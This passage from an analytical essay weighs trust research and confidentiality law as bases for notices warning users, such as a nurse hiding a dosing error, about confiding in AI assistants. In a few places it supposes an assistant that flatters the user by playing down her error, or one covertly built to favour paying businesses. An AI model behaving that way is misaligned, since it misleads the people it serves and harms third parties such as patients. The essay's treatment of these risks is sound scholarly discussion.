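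*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, comes closer to measuring confiding. People's trust in how well the system did its task was the strongest correlate of their stated willingness to give it personal text, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.57. Adding their beliefs about whether the system had a mind or will of its own (agency) did not improve the prediction. Trust in the system's ability therefore predicted willingness, as Lalot and Bertram's study would suggest, but the social side of the account contributed little directly.

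Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, surveyed 1,343 people in the United States, Britain and five countries of continental Europe who already used chatbots for emotional support. They measured four qualities, none of them an ABI factor. Perceived privacy was by far the strongest predictor of trust (0.49), followed by personalisation (0.26) and human-likeness (0.15), while perceived bias reduced trust slightly. The privacy and trust questions overlapped at 0.82, so some users may hardly separate the two ideas. This is a reason to put discretion near the top of a notice, although the usual ABI questionnaire barely covers it.

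Their other main finding limits what any notice based on trust could achieve. Trust predicted how often people used chatbots for support (0.35), but perceived benefits predicted it better (0.48). Among users aged 45 or over, and among those without a college degree, trust had no detectable connection with use. These users turned to chatbots for practical advantages such as being able to talk at any hour.

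Studies also disagree about whether human-likeness predicts trust. It did in Conversea, and weakly in the survey of emotional support, but *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found no significant correlation among university students. That study's seven dimensions of trust together explained 43.9% of the variation in the students' trust. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and Golino, 2025) adapted McAllister's rival model of cognitive and affective trust into a questionnaire and tested it on 1,000 Americans. The success of both models suggests that people apply ordinary interpersonal judgements to chatbots, but it is not evidence for the ABI headings over McAllister's.

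### A notice for the nurse

At least one research team has already used the three factors to work out what a chat service should show its users. *Understanding Trust Determinants in a Live Chat Service on Familial Cancer* reports focus groups and interviews in Germany about a service in which human advisers answer questions on inherited cancer. The researchers sorted what people wanted under ability, benevolence and integrity, and added a requirement that the adviser be human. Participants suggested photographs and short professional biographies to show users that the adviser was a person. An AI assistant has no biography, but researchers can use the same method to work out what it should disclose.

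Suppose the nurse's secret is a dosing error rather than the sedatives. She gave a patient twice the prescribed dose of a strong painkiller. He slept for most of the day and seemed well afterwards, and she did not report the error. Two nights later she opens a free ChatGPT account to ask whether he could still come to harm and whether she has to report it now.

She would first want to know whether a human confidant understood the drug. An assistant can be wrong about a dose and sound sure of it. It can also miss what she leaves out, such as the patient's failing kidneys, because it cannot look at his chart. In a long exchange it could lose track of a detail she gave at the start, and with memory switched on it could bring up the error in a later chat. Her wording can also skew the answer. Evans, Akrong and Wensley point out in *Perceived Factors of Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial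 Intelligence (GenAI)* that users can build their expectations into a question and get back an answer that fits them. If she writes that the dose was "a little high", the assistant may accept that description.

Ability also includes knowing who should hear about what, as it did for the manager in the 1995 example. The assistant may know the general rules on reporting medication errors but nothing about her hospital's rules.

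On this view, a notice about confessing should cover the assistant's accuracy, because the user takes the risk of confessing to get an answer, and a worthless answer gives her nothing in return. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of an assistant for people claiming public benefits, one participant thought the risk of a leak was smaller than the benefit of the information, "as long as that information is accurate".

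Under benevolence, the notice has to state whose interests shape the answers and who profits from the confession. At least three parties have interests here. It may be in her interest to keep quiet, in the patient's to have somebody check on him, and in OpenAI's to keep her using the product. An assistant that put the patient first would press her to report the error, and she ought to know that before she asks. One that aimed to please her might tell her not to worry. Lalot makes a related point to Kern when she warns against chatbots that endorse everything a user says. The disclosure about profit should cover OpenAI's use of chats in advertising and training.

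Participants in the benefits study were already asking who sponsored or ran the system. Some were more comfortable with one sponsored by a university or a local food bank than with one run by the state or federal government, which was the party that could act on what they revealed.

Integrity covers the rules on storage, review and reporting, and the provider's record of following them. OpenAI's rules are in its privacy policy. Its record is harder to summarise, but it should include the court order of May 2025, which made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted. OpenAI did not choose to break its word, but that did not help users who had relied on deletion.

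Put together, the notice might read like this:

> This assistant can be wrong about drugs and doses and still sound certain. It has only the details you give it, and it may not have your hospital's rules. If your interests and your patient's conflict, its answers may favour your patient. OpenAI runs this service. Depending on your settings, OpenAI may use what you write to choose the advertisements you see and to train later models. It keeps this chat until you delete it, and for up to 30 days afterwards. It checks chats for misuse, and people may read them. OpenAI may pass your words to the authorities if the law requires it, or if OpenAI itself decides that you have broken the law. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

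She could read this in under a minute, even at the end of a shift. It is also more useful to her than a privacy policy alone, which would not warn her about the quality of the advice or whose side the assistant takes. This is a good result for a model designed to explain why employees trust their managers.

### Which heading comes first

Lalot and Bertram's results and the 1995 paper suggest different orders for the disclosures. In the Basel study, ability and integrity mattered most, and Kern reports that benevolence was less important as long as the other two were present. But Mayer and colleagues thought the employee with a mistake to admit might keep quiet even when ability and integrity were present. A notice that followed the Basel ranking would put OpenAI's interests last or cut them to save space, while one that followed the 1995 example would put them first.

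A defender can answer that the two results concern different acts. Lalot and Bertram asked only general questions about trust in a chatbot and about personal information. Their chatbot, Conversea, was fictional, so participants had no employer or licensing board to fear and little reason to wonder whose interests it served. Mayer and colleagues themselves insisted that a question about trust must specify what the trustee is trusted to do. On this view, researchers should measure the ranking again for confessions that could get someone fired, and benevolence might well rank higher.

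It might also not rise. The employee in the 1995 example wants a protector, but many people who confess to an assistant want information, as the nurse does. They have good reason to care about the assistant's ability, even when the secret is serious.

Evans and colleagues report a 2024 argument by Singh and Mayer, a co-author of the 1995 model, that greater ability may lower trust in an AI system if people think it malevolent. An assistant that worked against the nurse would be more dangerous to her if it were good at its job. If Singh and Mayer are right, the factors' effects on trust do not simply add together, which makes any fixed ranking of the factors doubtful. It also means that a notice cannot reassure readers by describing the assistant's skill until they know what the skill is for.

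The defender's best reply is that the chatbot studies suggest users are most likely to misjudge benevolence. Participants thought Conversea kinder when it was personalised, and Mao and colleagues found that seeming human was associated only with seeming well-meaning. Users cannot tell from a name or a human manner who profits. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*, argue that people can sensibly rely on a system, or reject its output, only if they assess its trustworthiness accurately. A notice meant to help users do that should give most space to the facts they would otherwise get wrong, which here are facts about interests and profits, regardless of their weight in a regression.

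This reply is persuasive, but it changes the standard. The defender now wants to correct perceptions against the facts. Because the ABI model contains only perceptions, it can supply only the categories for that correction.

### Imagined conversations

Participants in the Basel study imagined a conversation and stated what they would be willing to do, but none of them confessed anything to Conversea. By the 1995 paper's standard, their answers are evidence of willingness, not of risk taking. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* acknowledges that its participants also reported willingness without disclosing anything, and that trust may not carry over into what people actually tell a chatbot.

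People's stated trust in AI can be higher or lower than their behaviour suggests. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people said they trusted an AI system and then did not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study whose participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by a similar amount after advice from either. A nurse who tells a survey that she would never confide in a chatbot may later do so, so the notice has to be in place for her too when she does.

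*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots and cybersecurity policy, observes that most earlier research on trust in AI was static, in that researchers asked people about past experience or showed them predetermined replies. Mao and colleagues also wrote their assistant's output in advance. This matters for a model with a feedback loop because a participant who sees one fixed display has no chance to be let down and reconsider.

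Defenders can fairly answer part of this objection. The 1995 paper recommends surveys for measuring willingness, so Lalot and Bertram used a suitable method to test the first half of the model, from perceptions to trust. Only the step from trust to confession lacks behavioural evidence. The evidence about human confidants is not much better on this point, because two of the three experiments by Gill and colleagues also used imaginary coworkers. Someone who accepts those experiments as a guide to confiding in people cannot consistently dismiss the Basel study for the same fault.

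This answer defends the model's fit to chatbots better than it defends the notice, which has to work on people who are about to type something real. The interviews and the diary study are more useful because they involved real confidences, but they did not estimate how much each of the three perceptions mattered.

### How much the notice must contain

The draft notice omits the memory feature, the outside vendors who may handle chats, and the possibility that OpenAI's assets, including her chat, could pass to a new owner. Each belongs under one of the three headings, but the ABI model provides no way to tell whether omitting them was a mistake.

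The 1995 formula has no weights to help rank the disclosures and no thresholds to help set a minimum. The lack of thresholds is a bigger problem on Evans and colleagues' reading, in which a person need not find all three qualities in a trustee before taking a particular risk. If a user can reasonably confess to an assistant based on its ability alone, it is hard to derive from the model that she must be told about the advertisements.

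Experiments could perhaps produce a ranking. Researchers could show different users versions of the notice that each leave out one item, and see which omissions change people's judgements. Mao and colleagues did something similar with their explanation box, but it had no reliable effect on any of the six perceptions they measured. Its effect on benevolence (0.15) looked promising until they corrected for the number of tests. Of the 138 people who saw the box, 34 did not recall an explanation afterwards. Everett and colleagues also describe mixed evidence on whether making AI systems more interpretable increases trust.

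A defender can correctly point out that the box explained a summary of a Reddit post and that no one had anything at stake. A nurse with a secret would probably pay more attention to a sentence about the authorities. If the defender adds that raising trust was never the purpose, the experiment needs another measure of success, such as whether users can afterwards say who may read their chat. That measure comes from outside the model.

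Any ranking that did emerge might not last or apply to other assistants. Everett and colleagues stress that people's grounds for trust differ between systems. In one meta-analysis they cite, performance predicted trust less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for general algorithms and automated vehicles. They add that findings about AI may go out of date because the systems change so fast. Providers would have to repeat the work for each kind of assistant and probably for each kind of confession.

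Defenders might make the more modest claim that the model provides a checklist, and that regulators or professional bodies decide how much detail each heading needs. Lalot's recommendations to Kern are similarly modest. She suggests that a chatbot could reveal the sources behind its conclusions and admit when it does not know, and that the law should hold developers responsible. She also stresses that the study does not settle whether trusting a chatbot is a good idea.

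The model works well as a checklist for ability, where the draft notice describes ChatGPT itself. Under benevolence and integrity, nearly every sentence is about OpenAI. Evans and colleagues expected something like this. They hold that AI systems do not inherently have benevolence or integrity, and that users who perceive these qualities may be confusing the program with its designers or the organisation that set its aims. Lalot and Bertram's participants attributed the qualities to Conversea, which had no company for them to examine. But most of what the nurse needs to know before she confesses to her assistant is about the company behind it.

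## The view that users can only trust the company

If the nurse mostly needs to know about OpenAI, perhaps OpenAI is who she has to trust. On this view, she relies on ChatGPT much as she relies on the lock of the medicine cupboard. She can sensibly ask whether the company wishes her well, but not whether ChatGPT or the lock does. The notice should therefore describe the company, which keeps her words and decides who else may read them.

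Philosophers make the case against trusting the assistant. Most ideas about how to trust a company come from organisational researchers, including the three who developed the ABI model.

### Reliance and trust

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that someone who trusts another person, rather than merely relying on him, depends on his goodwill towards her and so can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, by contrast, merely relied on him when they used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because his habits had nothing to do with them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, it is widely accepted that trust is more than mere reliance.

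Baier also analysed trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, giving B some control over C and some discretion about how to look after it. One of her examples is close to a confession. A person who tells a friend her troubles trusts the friend to listen and to keep them private, but usually not to remove the cause of the worry without asking. The friend may use her judgement about when to share what she heard, unless she has sworn absolute secrecy. The friend can also fail by doing too much, like a babysitter who paints the nursery purple.

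A friend who hears a confession both listens and keeps the secret. When the nurse confesses to ChatGPT, the assistant listens and replies, while OpenAI keeps the secret and has discretion over it. So if C, the thing entrusted, is the secret, then B, the party trusted with it, is the company. This argument is stronger than the one philosophers usually give because it doesn't need a theory of whether machines have minds.

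The usual argument appears in full in Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*. Ryan compares three accounts of trust. In all of them, A is confident that B will do something, believes B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to what B does. They differ over B's motive:

- On the rational account the motive does not matter. A simply predicts what B will do.
- On the affective account B acts out of goodwill, and the thought that A is counting on B helps to move B.
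- On the normative account B acts on a commitment to A, and A can rightly blame B for breaking it.

AI can satisfy the rational account, but Ryan argues that this account describes only reliance. In an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, so on the rational account they could trust him, although he has no regard for them. AI fails the affective account because it feels nothing and so cannot care what happens to a user. It fails the normative account because nobody can hold it responsible. Ryan concludes that people should speak of "reliable AI" and reserve the word "trust" for the organisations and individuals behind it.

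Ryan was objecting to the European Commission's expert group, which asked in its 2019 guidelines for AI technology itself to be trustworthy. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called that idea "conceptual nonsense", as *Keep Trusting* recounts. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis reach much the same conclusion about voice assistants in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*

These critics have a practical worry as well as a conceptual one. Ryan fears that calling a system trustworthy lets its makers pass responsibility to the machine. Everett and colleagues report the same concern and cite an experiment in which people felt less responsible for a simulated drone strike when an AI had advised them. However, the experiment measured how responsible users felt for their own decisions, not whether people blame a provider less once they trust its assistant.

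### Assistants trained on stated values

Ryan's paper concerns narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and treats any emotional reaction from such a system as programmed in advance. This description fits current assistants less well. Anthropic trains Claude with a written statement of values called a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. An assistant trained this way can state its principles, apply them to cases they don't explicitly cover, and refuse requests that conflict with them. It therefore comes much closer than a lock does to meeting Mayer and colleagues' definition of integrity.

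Whether an AI assistant meets the affective account depends on whether it feels anything, and we can't tell that from its conduct alone. The normative account is harder to apply. A well-trained assistant might qualify if trust requires only that the trustee act on a commitment, but it probably doesn't if trust also requires someone to blame, since the nurse could not sue it or have it struck off a register. The philosophers' argument is therefore weaker than it was in 2020, but it has not been refuted.

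The argument from control is stronger. In an ordinary chat, the assistant does not decide how long the servers keep a message or which contractor reads it. Even if Claude were entirely sincere about discretion, that would not affect a court order served on Anthropic.

The memory feature is an exception, because an assistant that draws on old chats partly decides what the nurse's husband learns when he borrows her laptop. Assistants that act for their users have more discretion. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) discusses assistants that could pay for a party venue from the user's bank account, or bargain with other people's assistants. An assistant that books a sick day for the nurse has to decide what reason to give. A notice that described only the company would omit these decisions.

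### The reply that people trust assistants anyway

Mayer and colleagues require only that the trustee seem to have a will, so a user who believes that ChatGPT has one can meet their definition of trust. Participants in the Conversea study did report trusting a chatbot. Ryan discusses a similar reply from Mark Coeckelbergh, who holds that people can have "quasi-trust" in a machine that seems to them something like another person. Ryan answers that this trust is misplaced and can deceive people about what the machine is and hide who is responsible for it.

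Manzini and colleagues have more sympathy for the reply. They accept that AI systems lack the inner states that trust between people involves, but point out that users who know this still experience the relationship as one of trust and can be harmed through it. They also question whether reliance is a better description, because reliance, in the philosophers' sense, rests on regular and predictable behaviour, and AI systems are often unpredictable. The nurse, for example, can predict what the cupboard lock will do tomorrow much better than what an assistant will say about her patient.

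Both sides could be right. Users may trust assistants, but wrongly rely on them to keep secrets. In that case, a page about OpenAI would not be enough, because a user might read it, then talk to a warm, attentive assistant and never connect the two. The notice would have to redirect her trust, perhaps by saying that ChatGPT cannot keep a secret and that OpenAI decides who sees what she writes.

Baier also suggests that proper trust should survive both parties' knowing about it, and that the trusted party should have had some chance to accept the trust or warn that it is unwelcome. Google's request that users not enter confidential information is such a warning. But if Gemini then responds to a hint of trouble by gently asking what happened, it invites the user to share what Google has asked them to withhold. A provider that is serious about refusing such confidences would also have to train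 its assistant not to invite them.

### The company as trustee

Companies may also fail the philosophers' tests, though Ryan thinks they can pass. On eBay, users rely on the website and its algorithms to work, but they trust the company and its staff to protect them from fraud. An airline passenger who gets poor service can resent the airline without resenting any one employee. Ryan notes that philosophers disagree about whether such trust is in the organisation itself or in its members. The difference matters to the nurse because the people who run a company may leave long before it deletes her chat.

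The profit motive is a bigger difficulty. Baier describes a shopkeeper whose customers rely on his wish for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while that wish does not cost him money. If its reputation matters enough, a provider may likewise keep secrets because leaks would drive users away. If it keeps them because it fears regulators, it resembles Potter's employer. On a strict reading of Baier, the nurse would also be relying on OpenAI rather than trusting it.

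Schoorman, Mayer and Davis did not need to settle this when they returned to their model in 2007, because they were again writing about perceptions. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust: Past, Present, and Future*, they argued that ability, benevolence and integrity also describe how people come to trust groups and whole organisations. A company easily meets their condition about volition, since OpenAI, for example, can decide whether to report its users.

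A notice about the provider would need different facts under the three headings than a notice about the assistant. Under ability, the provider would report how well it protects stored conversations, how many employees and contractors can open them, and what breaches it has had. Under benevolence, it would report how it earns its money and what it does when a user's interests conflict with its revenue. Under integrity, it would report its rules on releasing chats, how often it has released them, and whether it kept the promises in earlier versions of its policy. Ability changes most, because in the notice about the assistant it meant knowledge of drugs and doses, which this notice would not cover.

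The 2007 paper also says more than the first about controls, such as contracts and monitoring. When a risk is too great for the trust available, a control can lower the perceived risk until trust is enough. In the notation of the 1995 rule, the nurse confesses when

T > R − C

where T is her trust, R is the risk she perceives, and C is the amount by which the control reduces it. If OpenAI showed her that no employee could open her chat without a second person's approval, she might confess without thinking any better of OpenAI. The three authors repeat their earlier warning that very strong controls can keep trust from growing.

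Employees can judge whether an organisation is benevolent because they watch for years how it treats people. The nurse sees only a text box, so she may have no way to form a reliable view of OpenAI's goodwill, whatever she reads about it in the notice. Theories of trust between strangers may therefore fit her position better.

### Safeguards and roles

The sociologist Lynne Zucker's *Production of Trust* (1986) traces the history of such trust in the American economy from 1840 to 1920. It distinguishes three sources of trust. People may trust those they have dealt with before or know by reputation, those who share their background, or those backed by formal guarantees such as professional credentials, regulation and insurance. Immigration, internal migration and unstable businesses weakened the first two sources, and formal guarantees developed to replace them. These guarantees produce institution-based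 trust, which rests on the safeguards around a party rather than on knowledge of that party.

In *Initial Trust Formation in New Organizational Relationships* (1998), McKnight, Cummings and Chervany tried to explain why studies had found that people who had only just met often trusted each other a good deal, which is puzzling if trust grows with experience. They attributed this partly to a general disposition to trust and quick judgements based on reputation or group membership, and partly to institution-based trust, which they divided into two beliefs. Structural assurance is the belief that contracts, regulations and guarantees are in place. Situational normality is the belief that things are as they should be, as when a customer enters a bank and finds tidy staff, a solid building and careful handling of money.

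A provider can create situational normality while giving users very little protection. A calm design, a padlock symbol and a steady professional tone might reassure the nurse as the bank reassures its customers, but none of them limits what the provider may do. A notice based on McKnight and colleagues' theory should therefore concentrate on structural assurance. It would identify the outside bodies that inspect the provider, what they check, when they last checked it, and what a user can claim if the provider breaks its word. It would also have to name missing safeguards. A notice that listed only a security certificate could leave the nurse thinking that someone had also checked the rules on release to the police.

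In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (1996), Meyerson, Weick and Kramer asked how film crews and other short-lived teams manage to work together immediately. Members have no time to learn one another's character, so they deal with each other largely as roles. A camera operator expects certain things of any sound recordist and acts on that expectation from the first morning. It helps that someone with a reputation to protect chose the team, and that members may need to work together again.

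The nurse also has to decide quickly, and she may treat the assistant as if it had a role she already knows. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for medical advice and comes to expect the commitment that professional duties demand of a doctor. But people can base trust on a role only if they agree on what it requires. Anyone on a film set knows what a sound recordist does, but there is not yet a settled understanding of how an "AI assistant" treats a secret. In a notice based on roles, the provider would say which roles the assistant does not fill, for example that talking to ChatGPT is not talking to a doctor, a counsellor or the hospital's confidential helpline. The provider would then list the jobs of its people who may handle the conversation and say what each may do with it. The legal duties that come with such roles are a separate matter.

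These theories require the disclosure of facts about auditors, contracts, insurers and job descriptions, which a description of the assistant would never contain. They also make the provider's goodwill less important. Manzini and colleagues draw the same conclusion from philosophy. Some philosophers use "confidence", or "assured reliance", for what a patient feels towards a hospital whose staff she has never met, because she believes that professional norms and laws will govern how they treat her. Where the two sides may have competing interests, these philosophers think the relationship should rest on guarantees instead of trust. A provider and a user who confesses to its assistant fit that description well. But if the guarantees provide nearly all the protection, users are being told to trust the rules around the company rather than the company itself.

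### Whom people say they trust

Interviews can show whether people separate the company from its product. For *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 practitioners at 10 organisations that build, deploy or use large language models, including data scientists, legal teams, product managers and people who only used the systems. The researchers sorted the interviewees' comments about trust under the three ABI headings.

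The interviewees judged firms, staff and models by different signs. They took a firm's published research as evidence of ability, and its contracts, review boards and stated principles as evidence of benevolence and integrity. Many were not convinced that firms were benevolent and talked about the profit motive instead. Others accepted that a firm meant well but doubted that it could act on that while competing to develop and sell models. The interviewees judged employees by their publications, expertise and commitment to building ethical systems. When discussing models, they talked mostly about whether the system worked.

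Interviewees stopped making this separation when they discussed the benevolence of models. They merged a model's benevolence with that of the company that supplied the system, or of the employer that had given them access to it. This supports the company view, since people who try to say what a model intends end up talking about a firm. Lalot and Bertram found the opposite with Conversea, but their participants had no real company to think about, while Balayn and colleagues' interviewees dealt with suppliers at work.

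Some interviewees also extended trust from one product to another, trusting a supplier's language models because their organisations had found its older machine-learning systems trustworthy. One interviewee wondered whether this was a bad thing. A person who has used Google's email for fifteen years without trouble might tell Gemini a secret for the same reason, although the two services may treat her words differently. A notice about the company could encourage this mistake if it described the company's general record instead of its record with chats.

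Balayn and colleagues also found reliance without trust. Some organisations wanted to buy a language model to keep up with competitors but believed it was not yet trustworthy. The researchers were still analysing their transcripts when they reported these findings, and had recruited partly through personal contacts. Their interviewees were thinking about faulty output and damaged reputations, not confessions.

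The people in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* had more personal things to hide. The researchers interviewed ten Americans who had applied for food assistance and been rejected at least once, and had them try an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Applicants have to reveal their income, rent and household, and failing to report a change can end their benefits or lead to a fraud charge.

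Not every applicant preferred a university or a food bank to the government as the sponsor. One felt more secure with web addresses ending in .gov or .org. The study included only ten people, all recruited from one Reddit forum, so it cannot show how common either view is. It does show that the operator's name can matter a good deal and can affect people differently. The researchers recommend that such systems clearly disclose their institutional affiliation. The applicants' disagreement is a good reason to do so, because a designer cannot know in advance which operator a user has reason to fear.

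Knowing the operator was not always enough. One applicant regularly emailed case numbers and similar information to human caseworkers, but would have hesitated to give the assistant a case number and would have phoned first to ask if it was safe. The applicant's worry was about the machine, or about where its records went. Several participants also mistook the assistant's role, speaking as if it would decide their claims when it only gave information. Naming the sponsor would not correct that mistake.

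### Separate grounds for the assistant and its developer

Manzini and colleagues conclude that users need grounds for trusting both the assistant and its developer, and that grounds for trusting one are not automatically grounds for trusting the other. They divide these grounds into competence and alignment. Alignment means fitting the user's values and interests, and it combines the ABI model's benevolence and integrity. The nurse who gave a patient a double dose could therefore be wrong to trust the assistant's competence, the assistant's alignment, the developer's competence or the developer's alignment.

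| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It gives a wrong answer about the painkiller | It plays down the error to please her |
| Developer | A security failure exposes her chat | The company uses or releases her chat against her interests |

A provider could do well in one cell and badly in the one below it. An excellent answer about the painkiller doesn't show who will read the question, and a company with strict privacy rules can still offer an assistant that gets doses wrong. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks of an assistant as a friend that books holidays to suit her, when its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. The assistant may be very good at booking flights, but she is mistaken about the developer's interests, and more smooth bookings would only strengthen that mistake.

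This is a better basis for a notice than the company view alone, which would have left the nurse without a warning about wrong doses. It also explains why the ABI headings worked unevenly in the earlier draft notice, which listed facts about ChatGPT and OpenAI together as if they were a single trustee.

Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and outside governance. They suggest that developers publish the principles they commit to and a framework for testing and reducing risks, set up internal review bodies, and have teams independent of the builders test the models. Claims about privacy should be precise enough for someone to prove them false, such as "no employee can open a deleted chat after 30 days" rather than "we take your privacy seriously." Manzini and colleagues argue that good evidence can largely replace direct trust in a developer,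 provided that someone explains it properly to the public, since most documents of this kind are written for regulators and experts.

They do not expect a developer's own commitments to be enough. A company gets credit as soon as it signs up to principles and often faces few consequences for breaking them, so outside bodies have to check what it does. All six authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, but they argue for more scrutiny of companies like their employer, so self-interest is not an obvious explanation for their view. However, the paper is theoretical and does not test any of these measures on users.

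They also point out that "the developer" may be several companies. One firm can build a model, a second can turn it into an application, and a hospital can offer that application to its staff under its own name. If the nurse confesses through it, up to three organisations may hold her words or be able to demand them, but she sees only her employer's name. A notice about the company would have to list all three and specify which can read the chat.

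## The view that confidentiality rules should decide

The nurse could learn from a notice listing all three companies whom to ask about her secret, but not what any of them owes her. The third view starts with what they owe. A doctor who hears about the sedatives has a duty of confidentiality whether or not his patient finds him likeable. That duty, not research on what makes patients trust doctors, determines what he must tell her about the exceptions. On this view, a provider should likewise base its notice on what it owes its users.

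### What raises trust and what a provider owes

The main argument for this view is that trust theory explains people's perceptions, which cannot settle what a provider owes them. A warm tone may raise trust or, as with Conversea, make people more willing to share without raising it, but no provider owes its users a warm tone. A court could order OpenAI to hand over the nurse's chat. Knowing this would probably lower her trust and might stop her typing, but it is also one of the facts she most needs. A provider that chose its disclosures for their effect on trust would keep the warm tone and not tell her about the possible court order.

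The same argument arose in medicine long before chatbots existed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told a 19-year-old patient that a back operation carried roughly a 1% risk of paralysis, and the patient was left partly paralysed. The surgeon explained that mentioning the risk might put people off operations they needed. He may well have been right about how patients would react, but a federal appeals court in Washington rejected this as a general reason for silence. It held that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant, because the decision belongs to the patient.

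Supporters of trust theory can reply that this test needs its own theory of which facts are significant to a person at risk, because a duty to disclose "relevant" facts does not list them. The three headings of the ABI model provide such a list. A lawyer who ignored it might write three pages on storage periods without warning the nurse that the assistant can be wrong about a dose.

This is a good reply, but it gives psychology a smaller role, because the duty now sets the standard and research on trust helps to meet it. That research can also miss facts that people don't know to ask about. Most respondents to the DuckDuckGo survey did not know that the police can subpoena a chat, so a study of what they look for in an assistant might never identify subpoenas as something to disclose. The *Canterbury* test would identify them, because it depends on what a person would consider significant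 once she knew.

### What therapists say before treatment

Standard 4.02 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to discuss with clients the limits of confidentiality and the foreseeable uses of what clients tell them. They normally do this at the start and again when circumstances change. Those who work online must also explain the risks to privacy. A therapist might say that everything the client tells them is confidential unless the client is about to hurt someone seriously, a child is being abused, or a court orders the therapist to speak. Experiments have tested whether such statements make people hold back.

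An assistant that followed this standard would tell users, before they confided anything, the circumstances in which a confession could leave the chat. It would also have to raise the subject again when the conversation changed. Clients know when they are seeing a therapist, but the nurse might begin by asking about her rota and get to the sedatives twenty minutes later. Unlike a privacy policy linked from the sign-up page, the assistant can respond to that change when it happens.

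But copying the therapist's statement without the therapist's duty would mislead the nurse. A therapist lists exceptions to a rule of silence, and a client can sue or complain to a licensing board if the therapist breaks that rule. OpenAI's terms leave such releases largely to its own discretion, so it has no comparable rule to list exceptions to. If ChatGPT displayed a short list headed "limits of confidentiality", the nurse could reasonably conclude that everything else was confidential. Before displaying such a list, the provider would have to accept a duty of confidentiality or state plainly that it has none.

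### The duty to warn

One exception to therapist confidentiality comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) considers extending the case to AI companies. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, said during treatment that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. His doctors notified the campus police, who released him after he promised to stay away from her, and he later killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim, if that person can be identified. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 permit therapists to do so, and four do neither.

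Lior's main example is Jesse Van Rootselaar, whose ChatGPT account OpenAI suspended in June 2025 without telling the police. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Lior argues that a duty to warn may be easier to impose on software companies than on therapists because norms of confidentiality are weaker for software. Someone who holds the confidentiality view should reject that argument, because it uses users' existing lack of protection to justify protecting them even less. Therapists must breach a strong duty of confidentiality to warn a victim, which discourages them from doing it often.

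Lior also raises serious objections. Even trained clinicians struggle to predict violence, many chats have no identifiable victim, and a company that scanned millions of conversations would raise many false alarms. A broad duty could encourage surveillance, or lead companies to stop checking chats so that they never learn of a danger. Lior therefore prefers a narrow duty that applies to chats that automated systems have already flagged. Courts may soon have to decide the question. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who says OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous and failed to warn anyone named in his chat logs.

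Under a *Tarasoff* rule, the notice would state the threshold for disclosure and who would be told, such as "If you say you plan to seriously injure a particular person, we may tell that person and the police." The nurse has threatened nobody, so what she says about the sedatives would fall below that threshold. She could take comfort from the notice only if the provider gave up its wider discretion to report her.

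### Why therapy has a privilege

Confidentiality prevents a professional from volunteering a secret, while a privilege prevents a court from demanding it. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in the federal courts. Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer, had shot a man dead and then attended about 50 counselling sessions with a licensed social worker. The man's family sued and asked for the notes from those sessions. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the family could not have the notes.

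The majority reasoned that therapy depends on "confidence and trust", and that the mere possibility of disclosure could prevent it from working. It also refused to let judges weigh each patient's privacy against the need for evidence, because patients could not predict the outcome, which would make the privilege little better than none.

*Jaffee* makes it harder to separate duty sharply from trust, because the Court created a legal protection based partly on a theory of what makes people talk. Justice Antonin Scalia questioned that theory in his dissent, pointing out that people also confide in parents and friends without any privilege. Chatbot use may support his point, since many people confide in chatbots without a privilege.

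A notice modelled on *Jaffee* would be short. It would have to tell the nurse definitely whether a court could compel anyone to reveal her words. A notice that said "Your chats may have some legal protection" would leave her with the uncertainty that the Court wanted to avoid.

### Loyalty and context

Jack Balkin, a law professor, proposed a looser model in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary is someone who must act in another's interests, as a lawyer must for a client. Balkin argues that some online companies resemble fiduciaries because they invite people to trust them with sensitive information and users cannot see what the companies do with it. These companies would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though weaker ones than a doctor's. They could still make money from data, but not by winning people's trust and then using the data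 against them.

In Balkin's model, a warm tone becomes relevant again. A provider doesn't have to use one, but if it does so to draw out secrets, it takes on duties. Its notice would have to explain conflicts of interest, such as OpenAI's use of chats to choose advertisements. The provider could not cancel its duty of loyalty with a sentence in the terms of service.

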